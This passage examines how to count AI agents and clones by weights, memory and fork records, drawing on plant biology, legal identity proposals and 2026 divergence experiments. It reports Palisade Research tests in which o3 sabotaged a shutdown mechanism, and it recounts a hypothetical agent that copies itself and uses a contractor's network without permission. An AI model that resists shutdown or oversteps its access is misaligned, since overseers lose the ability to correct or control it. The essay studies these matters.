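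The word "subagent" covers more than this. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes helpers that inherit the main agent's whole conversation. Letta now does this by default, though users can choose to start a helper with only a prompt. An earlier version of Letta's *Subagents* listed the fork as one of seven built-in types. An agent with its own long memory can also work as another agent's subagent. Letta's example is a design specialist called Dora Designer that another agent brings in to review code. "Subagent" therefore describes a job that either a part or a separate individual can do.

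The software's labels don't settle how many agents there are either. On Letta's cloud service, a fresh subagent runs as a conversation linked to the main agent, but on a user's own computer it runs as a separate agent. Moving work from one to the other would change the official number of agents even if the subagents did exactly the same things.

A session is a better match for a module because it is partly independent and can multiply. In Letta, several conversations can run in parallel from one memory, and users can fork a conversation to make more, though the software does the copying. A single call to the model, in which it reads some text and produces more, is too slight to count as a module. The call leaves the weights unchanged and can influence later calls only through what the model wrote or did. Counting calls is a convenient way to measure computing power, but that is a different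 purpose from counting individuals.

One could reply that only agents with lasting memory should count. Selection needs differences that descendants can inherit, and a helper that leaves no lasting memory has little to pass on. This rule would count a copy but not a helper that searches files. It would also make agents easier to count than plants, because plants carry heritable material in every living cell, while most of what distinguishes an agent from others on the same weights is in its messages and memory store.

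Helpers that write to the memory are a harder case. Letta's reflection subagents review recent conversations and save lessons from them, and what each one chooses to save will influence later forks. But the next reflection helper starts from the agent's memory and conversations, and inherits nothing special from the previous helper. The rule can leave these helpers out too, since they influence the agent's descendants but have none of their own.

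It is less clear how long a memory has to last, but lasting until the next fork seems to be enough. Suppose an operator runs 100 helpers for a day, replaces the worst ones every hour with forks of the best, and deletes them all at midnight. None of the helpers has permanent memory, but selection acts on them all day. A short-lived session can therefore count as an individual if someone forks it often enough.

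Shared memory causes the opposite difficulty. If only persistence mattered, 300 conversations with one memory would count as one individual, which seems reasonable. But agents sharing an organisation's memory store would also count as one, even if each had years of private notes. The rule works better if it is based on how much lasting memory a copy has to itself. That amount varies, so some cases will remain unclear, as they do for an aspen with a half-rotten root.

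Memory also persists in units smaller than a copy. Letta's agents can store *skills*, files of instructions that travel with the rest of the memory. If people or agents keep copying a useful skill from one memory to another, it can spread among agents that have no common ancestor. It would then be a scaffolded reproducer, like genes and viruses. Counting can therefore move to a unit smaller than the copy, though that unit is a piece of text and not a smaller agent.

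This is a serious problem only if everything that selection acts on must be an individual. Prieto argues in *Individuality and Selection Redux* that selection can act on things that are not individuals. Godfrey-Smith tests any candidate by whether it meets the three conditions for natural selection. If it does, one can then ask how much evolution happens at that level. Copies with separate memories pass the test when operators fork the ones that work well. A skill can also pass, but a helper that reads files, reports and stops fails because nothing descends from it.

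## Deciding which copies belong to one clone

AI agents don't grow from a fertilised egg, so anyone counting their clones first has to decide what event starts a clone. That decision can change both the number of clones and which copies belong to each.

Biologists have the same trouble with organisms that reproduce asexually, and Clarke's 2010 survey lists thirteen rival definitions of a biological individual. She applied six of them to six cases, including a lobster's claw, a honeybee colony and a bacterium, and only a puppy met every definition. The definitions most useful for agents are based on sex, a single-celled start, or limits on inherited differences.

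### What counts as a fresh start in biology

Gorelick (2012), in *Mitosis circumscribes individuals; sex creates new individuals*, defends a version of Janzen's rule that only sex starts a new individual. By sex he means the cell division that halves the chromosomes, the later joining of two nuclei, and the chemical resetting that goes with them. He therefore counts Dolly, the cloned sheep, as the same individual as the ewe that supplied her genes. A rule based only on shared genes would count identical twins as one individual, but Gorelick counts them as two because the resetting finishes only after the embryo has split.

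Gorelick admits he has no idea what counts as an individual in bacteria, which don't have sex in this sense. Agents don't have sex either, so his rule can't apply to them unless we adapt it.

Richard Dawkins emphasized the single-celled bottleneck in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). As Clarke reports his argument, the cells of a plant that grows from one cell have little to compete over because they all copy the same genome. A strawberry runner, like an aspen root, can carry several genomes into the new plant, so a cell there may have closer relatives in the next plant than in its own. Dawkins concluded that a geneticist would see such a strawberry bed as "a population of cells" rather than a population of plants.

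A bottleneck only reduces the differences, because mutation starts again at the first cell division. It is also unclear how narrow the bottleneck has to be. Gorelick points out that the egg of most animals has not finished dividing when the sperm enters, so the supposed single cell already contains more than one nucleus. He asks how many cells or nuclei would be allowed if the rule permits a few. Clarke, following Godfrey-Smith, notes that the plant life cycle has two single-celled stages, a spore and a fertilised egg, and that a different kind of body grows from each. If the bottleneck rule is applied strictly, these bodies count as separate individuals, and parents never resemble their offspring.

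Clarke bases her own proposal on what the rival rules have in common, which is that sex, bottlenecks and a pig's skin all affect whether selection can act on an organism's parts separately from the whole. She therefore looks for any mechanism that limits *heritable variance in fitness* among the parts, meaning differences in reproductive success that the parts pass on. She asks four questions about the parts. Do they have inherited differences in fitness that don't come from genes? Do their genes differ? Do the genetic differences affect fitness? Can the parts pass those differences on in the long term? A mechanism that makes any of these answers "no" helps make the whole an individual. A pig's separate line of reproductive cells, for example, makes the last answer "no".

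Clarke (2013), in *The Multiple Realizability of Biological Individuals*, added a second requirement, that an individual must be able to take part in selection against others like it. She calls whatever maintains this ability *demarcation*. Sex is an example, since it makes individuals differ from one another. Mechanisms that suppress selection among the parts, which she calls *policing*, are not enough on their own. A human muscle cell has very little conflict inside it, yet nobody needs to count muscle cells to understand human evolution, because the body prevents them from leaving lasting descendants.

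Gorelick accepts Clarke's 2012 criterion but draws a different conclusion from it. He thinks that differences build up through ordinary cell division and that sex reduces them, contrary to the usual view that sex is the main source of variation. Biologists can therefore use the criterion to decide what to measure, but what counts as an individual depends on where they find inherited differences.

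### Why aphids and aspens divide the rules

Neither an aphid born without mating nor an aspen stem grown from a root has a sexual origin, but the rules treat them differently because only the aphid starts as a single cell.

| Rule | Aphid born without mating | Aspen stem grown from a root |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Part of an existing individual | Part of an existing individual |
| Bottleneck, as most people read it | New individual | Part of an existing individual |
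| Bottleneck, as Dawkins read it | New individual | Not an individual, and neither is the grove; count cells |
| Limits on inherited differences | Depends on how far selection acts within the clone | Depends on how far selection acts among stems, and several levels may count at once |

The disagreement about aphids affects predictions. In Clarke's example, every member of a clone carries the gene variant A1 at the start of summer. One aphid acquires a mutation, A2, that helps it reproduce, and by autumn 80 per cent of the clone carries A2. A biologist who counted the clone as one unchanging individual would wrongly expect next summer's clones to carry mostly A1. Clarke adds that this error is a real risk, because biologists now know that aphid clones vary and evolve internally.

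Such selection could still occur if all the individuals were genetically identical. Aphids inherit bacteria called *Buchnera* from their mothers, and differences between strains affect how many young an aphid is likely to have. Two aphids with exactly the same genes can therefore pass on different chances of success. These bacteria are a better analogy for forked agents than the aphid's own DNA, because a copy also inherits a memory store alongside its weights.

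### Four rules for agents

The easiest way to apply the sex rule to agents is to count them as one clone if their weights come from the same training run. Training from scratch usually starts with random numbers and produces a new set of weights, so it is the closest equivalent to conception. The clone would include every agent that runs on those weights or on *fine-tuned* versions of them, which developers make by training the weights further.

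Janzen also cared about genetic sameness, which suggests a stricter rule that copies belong to one clone only if they have the *same weights file*. Under that rule, fine-tuning would start a new clone, as the mutation for spines did in his dandelions.

The bottleneck rule becomes *same first memory store*. An agent that starts with an empty memory inherits only its weights from earlier agents, and it starts a new clone that includes all its later forks. Gorelick's emphasis on resetting also gives this rule some support. He counts identical twins separately, and two agents that start with empty memories on the same weights are rather like identical twins.

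Clarke's criterion suggests that two copies belong to one clone only if they run on the same weights file and their memories go back to the same first store, since copies can inherit differences in either weights or memory.

Suppose an operator starts two agents, Ana and Bo, from one weights file and gives each its own empty memory. The operator forks Ana into three running copies and Bo into two, then moves one of Bo's copies to fine-tuned weights. The four rules group these five copies as follows.

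| Rule | Groups | Clones |
|---|---|---|
| Same training run | All five copies | 1 |
| Same weights file | Ana's three with the unmoved Bo; the moved Bo | 2 |
| Same first memory store | Ana's three; both Bos | 2 |
| Same weights and memory together | Ana's three; the unmoved Bo; the moved Bo | 3 |

Two of the rules give the same number but group the unmoved Bo differently. The weights rule puts it with Ana's copies, and the memory rule puts it with the other Bo.

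The training-run rule is too broad for most purposes. It may work for comparing one company's model with another's, but it doesn't work for tracking Ana's notes as they displace Bo's. It also isn't always clear which run a model comes from. Developers can train a new model on an old one's answers, which passes on some of the old model's behaviour but none of its weights.

Identifying clones by weights file also ignores memory, and it can be too strict about the weights. Operators often store weights with fewer digits to save space, which changes most of the numbers slightly but may hardly affect what the model does. Under an exact-match rule, the smaller file would start a new clone. Relaxing the rule to allow similar weights means deciding how similar they must be, as relaxing Janzen's rule did for old trees.

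The first-memory rule works less well for the Bo that moved, because its notes are intact but a different model now reads them. The new model will probably follow a note never to release software on a Friday much as the old one did. But given a note to check the risky cases first, it may judge different cases to be risky. The same text may therefore produce different behaviour after the move. The rule would still count the result as Bo even if an operator moved the memory to another company's model.

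"First memory" also needs a careful definition. Ana's and Bo's memory stores both started empty, so they count as two first memories only if the rule goes by the store rather than its contents. The same applies when a company launches a thousand agents with identical starter notes. If someone later merges Ana's memory with Bo's, the result has two first memories and belongs wholly to neither clone, much like marmosets that exchange cells in the womb.

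Requiring both weights and memory to match avoids grouping unlike copies at the outset, but it makes ordinary maintenance look like reproduction. Suppose the operator moves all the copies to a slightly better model every month. Each move ends every existing clone and starts a replacement, so Ana's line founds twelve new clones in a year without gaining a copy. Anyone measuring success by the clone founding rate would have to leave out these upgrades.

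The joint rule also only approximates Clarke's criterion, which would include every inherited difference that affects fitness, even those that arise after a fork. If copies needed identical memories to belong to the same clone, each of the five copies would soon be its own clone. Grouping copies by their first memory keeps relatives together but hides some differences among them.

Clarke's criterion would also depend on how the operator manages the copies. If the operator merges the memories of Ana's three copies every night and gives the merged memory to all three, few differences last long enough for selection to act on them. This merging is policing in Clarke's sense, and it makes the group a better candidate for a single individual. If the operator stopped merging, the group would become a weaker candidate, even though the copies' ancestry would be the same.

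The joint rule has a practical advantage for record-keeping because its groups are the smallest of the four, and anyone can combine them later to get the count by training run, weights or memory. Someone who has recorded only memories can't work out which copies ran on which weights.

Suppose that over the next week the operator forks the moved Bo until four of it are running, while the other copies carry on unchanged. Counting by first memory, Bo's clone has grown from two copies to five and overtaken Ana's three, which suggests that Bo's notes are useful, while counting by weights, the fine-tuned group has grown from one to four, which suggests that the fine-tuning helped. The joint count shows that the Bo on the original weights has not multiplied, so Bo's notes are probably not enough by themselves. No copy has both Ana's notes and the fine-tuned weights, so the operator can't tell whether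 the fine-tuning helps by itself or only in combination with Bo's notes. The operator could create such a copy to find out, though with so few copies the result might still be due to luck.

The best rule therefore depends on where the trait being tracked is stored. Someone tracking a habit that an agent wrote into its notes should group copies by memory, while someone tracking a tendency that came from fine-tuning should group them by weights. If nobody knows where the trait comes from, recording both is safer.

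### How botanists take a census

After choosing a rule, we still have to find out which individuals satisfy it. Clarke could not tell whether her aspen grove had a single sexual origin, because it might have grown from one seed, from many, or from runners that came from somewhere else. She writes that where plants stay visibly joined, botanists often assume that each seedling has new genes and each shoot has the genes of the plant it is attached to. This shortcut doesn't work in an old grove where the connections have rotted.

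Botanists solve most of this problem with genetic markers. They take leaves from stems across the site, often at regular points on a grid, and read the DNA of each at several places where members of the species tend to differ. Common choices are short sequences that repeat a variable number of times. They group stems that match at every marker, and the number of groups is an estimate of the number of genets.

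The estimate can be too low if unrelated plants match by chance. If two unrelated aspens have a one in ten chance of matching at any given marker, and the markers vary independently, the chance of matching at seven of them is one in ten million. Siblings match more often, so a stand with many siblings needs more markers. The estimate can also be too high, because a mutation or a laboratory mistake can make one genet look like two. Botanists therefore check samples that differ at only one marker and may count them as one genet.

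Genetic markers measure similarity, which is only indirect evidence of how a plant began. A dandelion grown from an unfertilised seed will match its mother, but the match doesn't show whether the dandelion is a new individual.

Once the samples are in groups, a common summary is *clonal richness*:

*R* = (*G* − 1) / (*N* − 1)

where *G* is the number of clones found and *N* is the number of samples, which must be more than one. Subtracting one from each number fixes the ends of the scale. *R* is 0 if all the samples belong to one clone and 1 if every sample belongs to a different clone.

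The original five copies of Ana and Bo form two clones when grouped by first memory, so *R* is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.25. Grouping by weights file also gives 0.25, although the clones have different members. Clonal richness does not measure how large each clone is. It also tends to fall as botanists sample more stems from the same patch. If Ana had 300 copies and Bo had 200, *R* would drop to about 0.002, although the proportions would be the same.

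The *effective number of clones* does take size into account. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each clone's share of the copies:

effective number = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …)

where *p*₁ is the first clone's share, *p*₂ is the second's, and so on. If someone picks a copy at random, puts it back and picks again, the sum of the squares is the chance that both picks come from the same clone. The effective number is how many equally large clones would give that same chance.

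Grouping the copies by first memory gives Ana three-fifths of them and Bo two-fifths. The squares of these shares, 0.36 and 0.16, add up to 0.52, so the effective number of clones is 1/0.52, or 1.92, close to the 2 that two clones of equal size would give. Grouping by weights file gives shares of four-fifths and one-fifth, which lowers the effective number to 1.47. The joint rule gives a clonal richness of 0.50 and an effective number of 2.27, while the training-run rule gives a clonal richness of 0 and an effective number of 1.

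These measures are useful for different questions. If 99 of 100 copies descend from Ana and one from Bo, there are two clones to choose from when making the next fork. But the effective number is only 1.02, because a copy picked at random is almost certain to be one of Ana's.

### What could serve as markers for agents

An obvious marker for weights is a *hash*, a short string that a program calculates from a file. Identical files give the same hash, and changing even one digit gives a different one. An operator can check whether two machines have the same weights by comparing two hashes instead of billions of numbers.

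An aspen with one mutation still matches its relatives at the other DNA markers, but a slightly altered weights file has an entirely different hash. Even saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, which can make one model look like two. A matching hash shows that two copies use the same weights, but not whether one descends from the other. In the example, Ana's three copies and the unmoved Bo would all have the same hash.

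Often the operator can't calculate a hash, because many agents use a model over the internet and the company that provides it doesn't share the weights. The operator sees only the model's name, and the company may change the weights without changing the name. A census by name could then miss the start of a new clone.

Fork records are more informative because they show descent directly. Each time an operator forks an agent, the software can record which copy was the parent, which is new, when the fork happened and what weights and memory the new copy received. Botanists have no such record for Pando, so they have to work out its history from living stems.

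These records can miss copies, because people can export an agent and load it on another machine, or copy its files by hand, without creating a record. The new copy will seem to have no parent, and a census will list it as the founder of a clone. If the record of one Ana fork were missing, the count by first memory would rise from two clones to three, clonal richness would double to 0.50, and the effective number would rise from 1.92 to 2.78. A botanist who misread a DNA sample would make the same kind of mistake, but someone who wants to hide a connection between agents can also delete or forge their records.

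The agents' memories can help fill the gaps. Scholars trace the history of old manuscripts by looking for shared copying errors, and the same method could work on agents' notes. If two copies record the same wrong date for a meeting, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor. However, an agent may remove this evidence when it corrects or rewrites its notes. Copies with no common ancestor can also look related because they received the same skill file or started from the same template.

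An operator could make clones easier to identify by putting a unique random code in every new memory store. Forks would inherit the code, so anyone counting clones later would only have to read it. The method would fail if an agent deleted the code while tidying its notes, or if someone pasted the code into an unrelated memory. Combining the code with weight hashes and fork records should be more reliable than using any one of them, because they are likely to fail for different reasons.

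### Counting agents in order to blame them

A court may need a different count. The seventeen instances in *How to Count AIs* come from a story set in 2030. A household asks an agent to speed up its internet connection, and the agent copies itself and brings in agents built on other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection without permission. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others accepts responsibility.

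The article separates two tasks that a legal system would face. The first, which it calls *thin* identity, is to connect an agent's actions to a human who can answer for them, much as banking rules connect payments to known customers. The second, *thick* identity, is to sort the agents themselves into lasting units with stable and coherent goals. The article proposes thick identity so that the law can penalise agents directly when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm. The proposal doesn't assume that agents are conscious, only that they change their behaviour when a penalty would get in the way of their goals.

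A penalty of this kind works only if it sets back the wrongdoer's goals. The article illustrates this with twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever Betty does something wrong, people blame Anna. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her, and the law has to treat the twins as two agents. But suppose each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants. Anna might then confess to everything so that Betty can carry on. The law would have to treat them as one agent and punish both.

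In both versions the twins have the same genes, the same birth and the same two bodies, so only their goals affect the count. For Ana and Bo, this approach could give any number from one to five. The five copies are one agent if they share one aim and don't care which of them achieves it, and five agents if each cares only about its own user's task. A legal unit could also include agents with no common ancestor, such as an Ana and another company's agent that work towards the same goal.

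Goals are hard to observe, as the article acknowledges. Two copies may behave alike for different reasons, or differently in pursuit of the same goal. The article cites tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behaviour in AI, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them the computer held their only copy and they would never run again. The article takes this as a sign that some models care about their copies. That is possible, but the result doesn't show whether the difference came from the statement about copies or the one about never running again.

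The article proposes creating a legal unit instead of trying to discover a natural one. Identifiable humans would own this "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, and AI agents would run it. The A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, and each of its official actions would need a secure digital certificate. The agents in charge would have good reason to share the certificate only with agents that had the same goals, since others might waste or steal the A-corp's money and computing power. A-corps that chose badly would run out of resources and disappear. The article predicts that the remaining A-corps would, in time, behave like single agents with coherent goals. This prediction rests on reasoning about incentives, and it depends on A-corps losing enough resources through bad choices to be eliminated.

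This process is a form of selection that acts on A-corps rather than clones. An A-corp can survive even if its owners replace every agent in it with unrelated ones, just as a company can continue after all its original staff have left. For liability, it would still be the same defendant with the same assets, but someone studying fitness would record that the old lineages had ended and new ones had replaced them.

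A court may also treat copies separately when a study of fitness would group them as one clone. Suppose two of Ana's copies work for different owners, and one commits fraud using a method from notes that both inherited. A court would have good reason to hold only that copy and its owner responsible. But someone trying to predict whether the method will spread would need to count both copies, along with any forks that carry the same notes. Deleting the guilty copy might satisfy the court, but the remaining copies could still spread the method.

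Courts can sometimes manage without an accurate count. In a Brazilian paternity case the article mentions, a DNA test couldn't show which of two identical twins was the father, and neither would admit to it, so the court ordered both to pay child support. This provided for the child, but a biologist measuring the twins' fitness could not count the child as the offspring of both.

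## How far copies with identical weights come apart

The case for counting a whole clone as one individual depends on its parts being alike. Geneticists can check this in plants by reading the DNA of many stems from one clone. In 2026, two research teams ran a comparable test on AI agents by starting sets of them from the same point, letting them run, and comparing the results.

### Mutations within a plant clone

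A plant cell may miscopy some of its DNA whenever it divides. Because plants don't set their reproductive cells apart as most animals do, a mutation in a growing tip can spread to a new stem or get into a seed. According to *Mosaic Accumulation of Somatic Genetic Variation and Estimates of Age*, a 2026 study of a reef-building coral, mutations in body cells can reach sexual offspring in all plants and in some early-branching animals.

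Some of the clearest evidence comes from eelgrass (*Zostera marina*), a flowering plant that forms underwater meadows. In the Baltic Sea, one clone can cover thousands of square metres. *Somatic genetic drift and multilevel selection in a clonal seagrass* (Yu, Boström and colleagues, 2020) examines a clone about a thousand years old. The team read its DNA more than 1,000 times over, because a mutation present in only a few cells is easy to miss. *The evolving clone*, one team member's account of the work, reports protein-changing mutations in hundreds of genes. More than 7,000 mutations were as common as expected if every cell in a ramet carried them.

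A mutation that starts in one cell can take over a whole shoot by chance, even if it has no effect on the plant. Yu, Renton and colleagues (2024), in *A somatic genetic clock for clonal species*, looked at eelgrass growing tips under a microscope and estimated that the outer layer has between seven and twelve stem cells, of which three or four found each new shoot. Suppose one stem cell in ten carries a mutation and three of the ten found the next shoot. There is a 70 per cent chance that the new shoot lacks the mutation. Otherwise, a third of its founding cells carry the mutation, compared with a tenth of the stem cells in the parent shoot. After several rounds, either all the stem cells in a shoot carry the mutation or none do, so differences between cells in one shoot have become differences between shoots.

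The team measured how fast such mutations build up in cultivated clones 4 and 17 years old. The rate was 4.6 per billion DNA letters per year, and it hardly depended on how often the plant branched. They applied this rate to 20 wild populations and found clones up to 1,403 years old. At that age, a shoot would differ from the original seed at about six letters in every million, and two shoots that separated early would still match at more than 99.99 per cent of their DNA. Janzen's assumption is therefore a good approximation for eelgrass if we count letters, but the letters that differ alter hundreds of genes.

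The evidence from Pando is weaker. *Mosaic of somatic mutations in one of Earth's largest organisms, Pando* reports 3,942 candidate mutations in samples from 89 stems. When the researchers sequenced some samples repeatedly, the results often disagreed. They concluded either that they had missed about 80 per cent of the real mutations or that only about 20 per cent of their candidates were real, which would leave fewer than 800. Both the journal's reviewers doubted that the data were good enough to identify such mutations reliably.

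One reviewer was particularly worried that neighbouring stems in Pando were hardly more alike than distant ones. In a clone that spreads through its roots, neighbours ought to share recent mutations, so the lack of pattern could mean that many of the mutations are laboratory errors, though it could also be real. *Aging in a Long-Lived Clonal Tree* (2010) examined 719 stems from 20 aspen clones at 14 DNA markers and counted a mutation only if two repeat tests confirmed it. There too, each stem seemed to have built up mutations independently, though the researchers had chosen widely spaced stems. Pando's stems almost certainly differ genetically, but nobody knows by how much.

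### Thirteen agents on one island

An agent can change much faster than an aspen because it writes notes about what happens to it. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents that start out the same can diverge in this way. They built an agent called Eko from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and gave it a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Eko had no task. Its instructions described it as curious and easily bored, and whenever it stopped, the software told it to carry on with whatever it wanted to do.

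Thirteen Ekos each spent thirty hours alone on a separate island. They began with the same surroundings and the same nearly blank notes, and their instructions differed only in a random session code. Every hour the software reset the island and cleared the conversation, keeping only the files the agent had written.

The agents made some of the same discoveries. Twelve of the thirteen recorded that they could reach higher ground by jumping and moving at the same time, and almost all found that throwing the rock hard enough produces extra cubes. They differed in other ways. Eight reached the top of the Spire, the island's highest point, the first in hour 2 and the last in hour 30. Three of the eight climbed a column of cubes, while the other five used the rock as a step. Four agents built a tower at least ten blocks high. Seven recorded that an object goes further if the agent throws it in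 mid-jump.

Agents 9 and 12 both recorded something false, but only agent 9 corrected its mistake. Agent 9 wrote early on that the rock could not be placed. In hour 2 it tried again from higher up, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the Spire. It later wrote out the route in ten steps. Agent 12 concluded that a jump raised it by only about two centimetres and was useless for climbing. It marked this as verified and added "Climbing is a dead end". This note discouraged the test that would have corrected the mistake, and agent 12 never set foot on a raised platform. It spent most of its time arranging cubes into pictures on the ground, including a butterfly, an anchor and a sailboat.

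The results on who reached the Spire and when are firmer than those on the agents' notes and activities, because they come from recordings of the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7, the same model that the agents ran on, sorted the notes and activities into a fixed list of types, so those results would miss any differences that the list left out.

The team also ran five agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, and both groups did much less. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, and no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground. This suggests that the weights strongly influence what a copy is likely to try, while its history affects which of those things it does. But each model ran in its own company's coding software, which may explain part of the difference.

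### Notes that change what an agent can do

Agents with different histories can still be equally good at everything, so Cloos and colleagues tested whether the notes affected performance. They gave each experienced agent an hour on each of four tasks and compared it with thirteen new agents whose notes were blank. One task was to build as many five-block towers as possible. The island's twelve cubes are enough for two. Eight of the thirteen experienced agents built more than two, and the best built 16. Only two of the new agents built more than two, and the best built six.

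The researchers then deleted individual pieces of knowledge. When they removed every mention of making cubes with the rock from agent 2's files, its average fell from six towers to two, while its scores on the other three tasks stayed about the same. Agent 7's notes contained the false belief that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. After the researchers deleted that belief, the agent built taller towers.

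Deleting a note could also help with one task and hurt with another. Agent 1 had learned to throw in mid-jump, and it took 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire with its note on this technique and 19 minutes without it. But when the aim was to get as many objects as possible onto the Spire, it did better without the note, probably because it went back to carrying objects up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

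These tests come close to an experiment on inheritance, although the researchers did not present them that way. To measure agent 2's ability, they ran it five times on each task from the same saved files. This amounts to making five new copies of one parent, with its notes but not its last conversation. The copies with the full notes kept the parent's skill, and those whose notes lacked the rock technique mostly lost it. Agent 12 passed on its mistake in the same way. When the researchers restarted it from its saved notes, it still didn't climb onto a platform.

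### Swapping memories and personas

The notes on the island were mostly about practical skills, whereas Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) studied social behaviour in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They created fifty agents that all used the weights of the open model Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Each agent had a *persona* (a written description of a character) and a memory that it wrote for itself. The agents could post in public, send private messages or join group discussions, and nobody gave them a goal.

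The researchers ran this society ten times from identical starting conditions. The runs differed only because the model generates its words partly at random, which also affects the timing of events. Each persona had ten copies, one in each world, so the researchers could see whether the copies made the same friends.

The agents mostly formed different lasting partnerships in each world. Two agents counted as lasting partners if they were in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Of the 1,225 possible pairs, 544 became lasting partners in at least one world, but 370 of those did so in only one. That is close to the 360 expected if each agent kept its usual number of partners but chose them at random. However, 23 pairs became partners in four or more worlds, about twice as many as expected by chance. This excess did not appear when the experiment was repeated with another model, Llama 4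 Scout.

The society as a whole varied less across the ten worlds than the friendships in it did. Alisch and colleagues judged 32 of 37 overall measures to be stable, although their test allowed a good deal of variation. In every world, the agents first contacted many others and then settled on a few. A researcher could therefore learn a lot about the whole population from one run, but much less about what a particular copy would do.

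To find out how much of an agent's behaviour came from its memory, the team added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona to one world and used it as a donor. They paired it with each of twenty ordinary agents. For each pair, they tested the ordinary agent's persona with the donor's memory, and the donor's persona with the ordinary agent's memory. Each combination completed 40 tasks, which gave 105 measurements of its behaviour.

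The results are on a scale from 0, the centre of the ordinary population, to 1, the authoritarian agent's most extreme result.

| Persona | Memory | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

The paper describes both transplants as moving the recipient about 60 per cent of the way to the donor. The averages in the table are 59 per cent for memory and 53 per cent for persona. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the gap is small and may not hold for other donors, since all 20 pairs used the same donor. The two influences are also hard to separate completely, because an authoritarian agent wrote the authoritarian memory, and any agent that receives it also gets some of the donor's character.

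A fork normally copies both persona and memory, so the new copy should at first behave very much like its parent. But operators sometimes give the copy a new role. These results suggest that rewriting the persona would remove only part of the resemblance, because the inherited memory would still make the copy behave more like its parent.

The team also swapped agents' memories and conversation histories inside a running world, which is closer to what happens in a fork. By then the authoritarian agent had fallen silent. An ordinary agent that received its memory and history kept its own persona but took no actions on the platforms for 24 hours, compared with 49 without the swap.

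In another exchange, the team swapped the memories and histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, but left their names and personas in place. Jacquelynn's account, now with Leonard's memory, sent 1,148 messages to particular agents in a day, compared with 53 without the swap. Leonard's regular partner, Mary, sent 574 messages to his account without the swap. With the swap, she followed his memory to Jacquelynn's account, sending 30 messages there and none to Leonard's.

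However, Leonard's account still followed Mary's posts, so the agent now using it, which had Jacquelynn's memory, kept replying to her. An agent's behaviour also depends on the input it receives, and forking its memory may not carry over the connections that supply that input. Each of these exchanges involved one pair for one day, so they are better evidence that such effects can happen than of how large they usually are.

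### Forty copies that all said 37

Copies without a history can give nearly identical answers. On 22 November 2026, Artificial Wasteland's *The Same Dice* reported a test of 320 fresh instances of one Claude model, none of which could communicate with the others. The experimenters recorded their predictions beforehand. They asked forty instances to pick a number from 1 to 100, and all forty said 37. All forty also chose 7 when the range was 1 to 10, and October when asked for a month. When asked for any city in the world, 39 said Lisbon and one said Kyoto.

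When YouGov asked 2,241 British adults for a random number from 1 to 10, a third chose 7. Two respondents picked at random would agree about 17 per cent of the time, while two of these copies always agreed.

In other groups of forty, each member had to choose a number that few others in the group would choose. Their success depended on the resources they had.

| What the copies had | Most common answers | Different numbers |
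|---|---|---|
| No request to differ | 37 (all 40) | 1 |
| A request to differ | 60 (18 copies) | 14 |
| The same request and a warning that their surroundings were shared | 58 and 86 (9 copies each) | 14 |
| The same request and a private token | None given more than twice | 32 |

Many copies in the second group looked for something random in their surroundings, found a session identifier, and turned it into a number. The identifier was the same for all of them, so 18 copies arrived at the number 60. Copies with private tokens produced 32 different numbers, close to the average of about 33 for forty rolls of a hundred-sided die.

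This evidence is weaker than that from the other two experiments. Instances of Claude build the Artificial Wasteland site, so the same family of models both ran the test and took it. The test also covered only one model and seven small choices. Still, forty identical answers out of forty are hard to attribute to chance, and the discoveries that nearly all the Ekos shared support the same conclusion.

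The results are consistent if small differences accumulate. Suppose two copies facing the same situation have a 99 per cent chance of making the same choice. They will look almost identical in a short test, but the chance that they make the same choice 300 times in a row is only about 5 per cent. Once they choose differently, they see different results, write different notes and start the next hour with different information. The island agents had thirty hours to diverge, while the copies that all said 37 had only just started.

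The private tokens show that even a short piece of text can make copies with the same weights behave differently, at least when they are trying to differ. The similarity of fresh copies therefore depends on giving them the same text as well as the same weights. Two forks share both when they split, so they should behave alike at first and may then diverge.

How fast forks diverge is an open question. The island agents began with almost no notes, whereas a fork may start with months of them. A long shared history could keep two forks alike for longer, because both would go on following the same advice. Agent 12's note about jumping would probably have that effect. But a fork with more skills also has more possible next actions, which might make the copies diverge sooner. Someone could measure this by forking the same agent after 1, 10 and 30 hours and comparing how quickly the copies' behaviour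 diverges.

### Whether the differences affect copying

Copies with the same weights can differ, and new copies can inherit the differences. Natural selection also requires these differences to affect how many descendants each copy leaves, which neither team measured. All thirteen Ekos ran for thirty hours whether they climbed the Spire or drew sailboats. In the simulated society, an agent kept its place even if it stopped talking. The researchers made extra copies only for their own tests, and an agent did not get more copies by doing well.

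Per-copy fitness depends on how the operator chooses which agents to fork, so a high score doesn't guarantee it. Agent 1's note about throwing in mid-jump would be a reason to fork it if the operator wanted blocks on the Spire quickly, but would count against it if the operator wanted as many objects up there as possible. If the operator chose agents by price or forked the most recent one, the note might make no difference.

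A direct test would need only a few changes to the island experiment. The researchers could start with 20 copies of agent 2 and delete the rock technique from half of them. After each round of tower building, they would close the ten copies with the fewest towers and fork the other ten. If the technique affects copying, it should spread through the group over several rounds. A second group could do the same work while the researchers chose at random which copies to close, so the technique might still become more common, but only by chance.

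The eelgrass research has a similar gap. The 2020 study concentrated on mutations that spread by chance. *The evolving clone* explains that mutations that help the plant will be hard to find, because each one spreads together with all the harmless mutations in the same cell.

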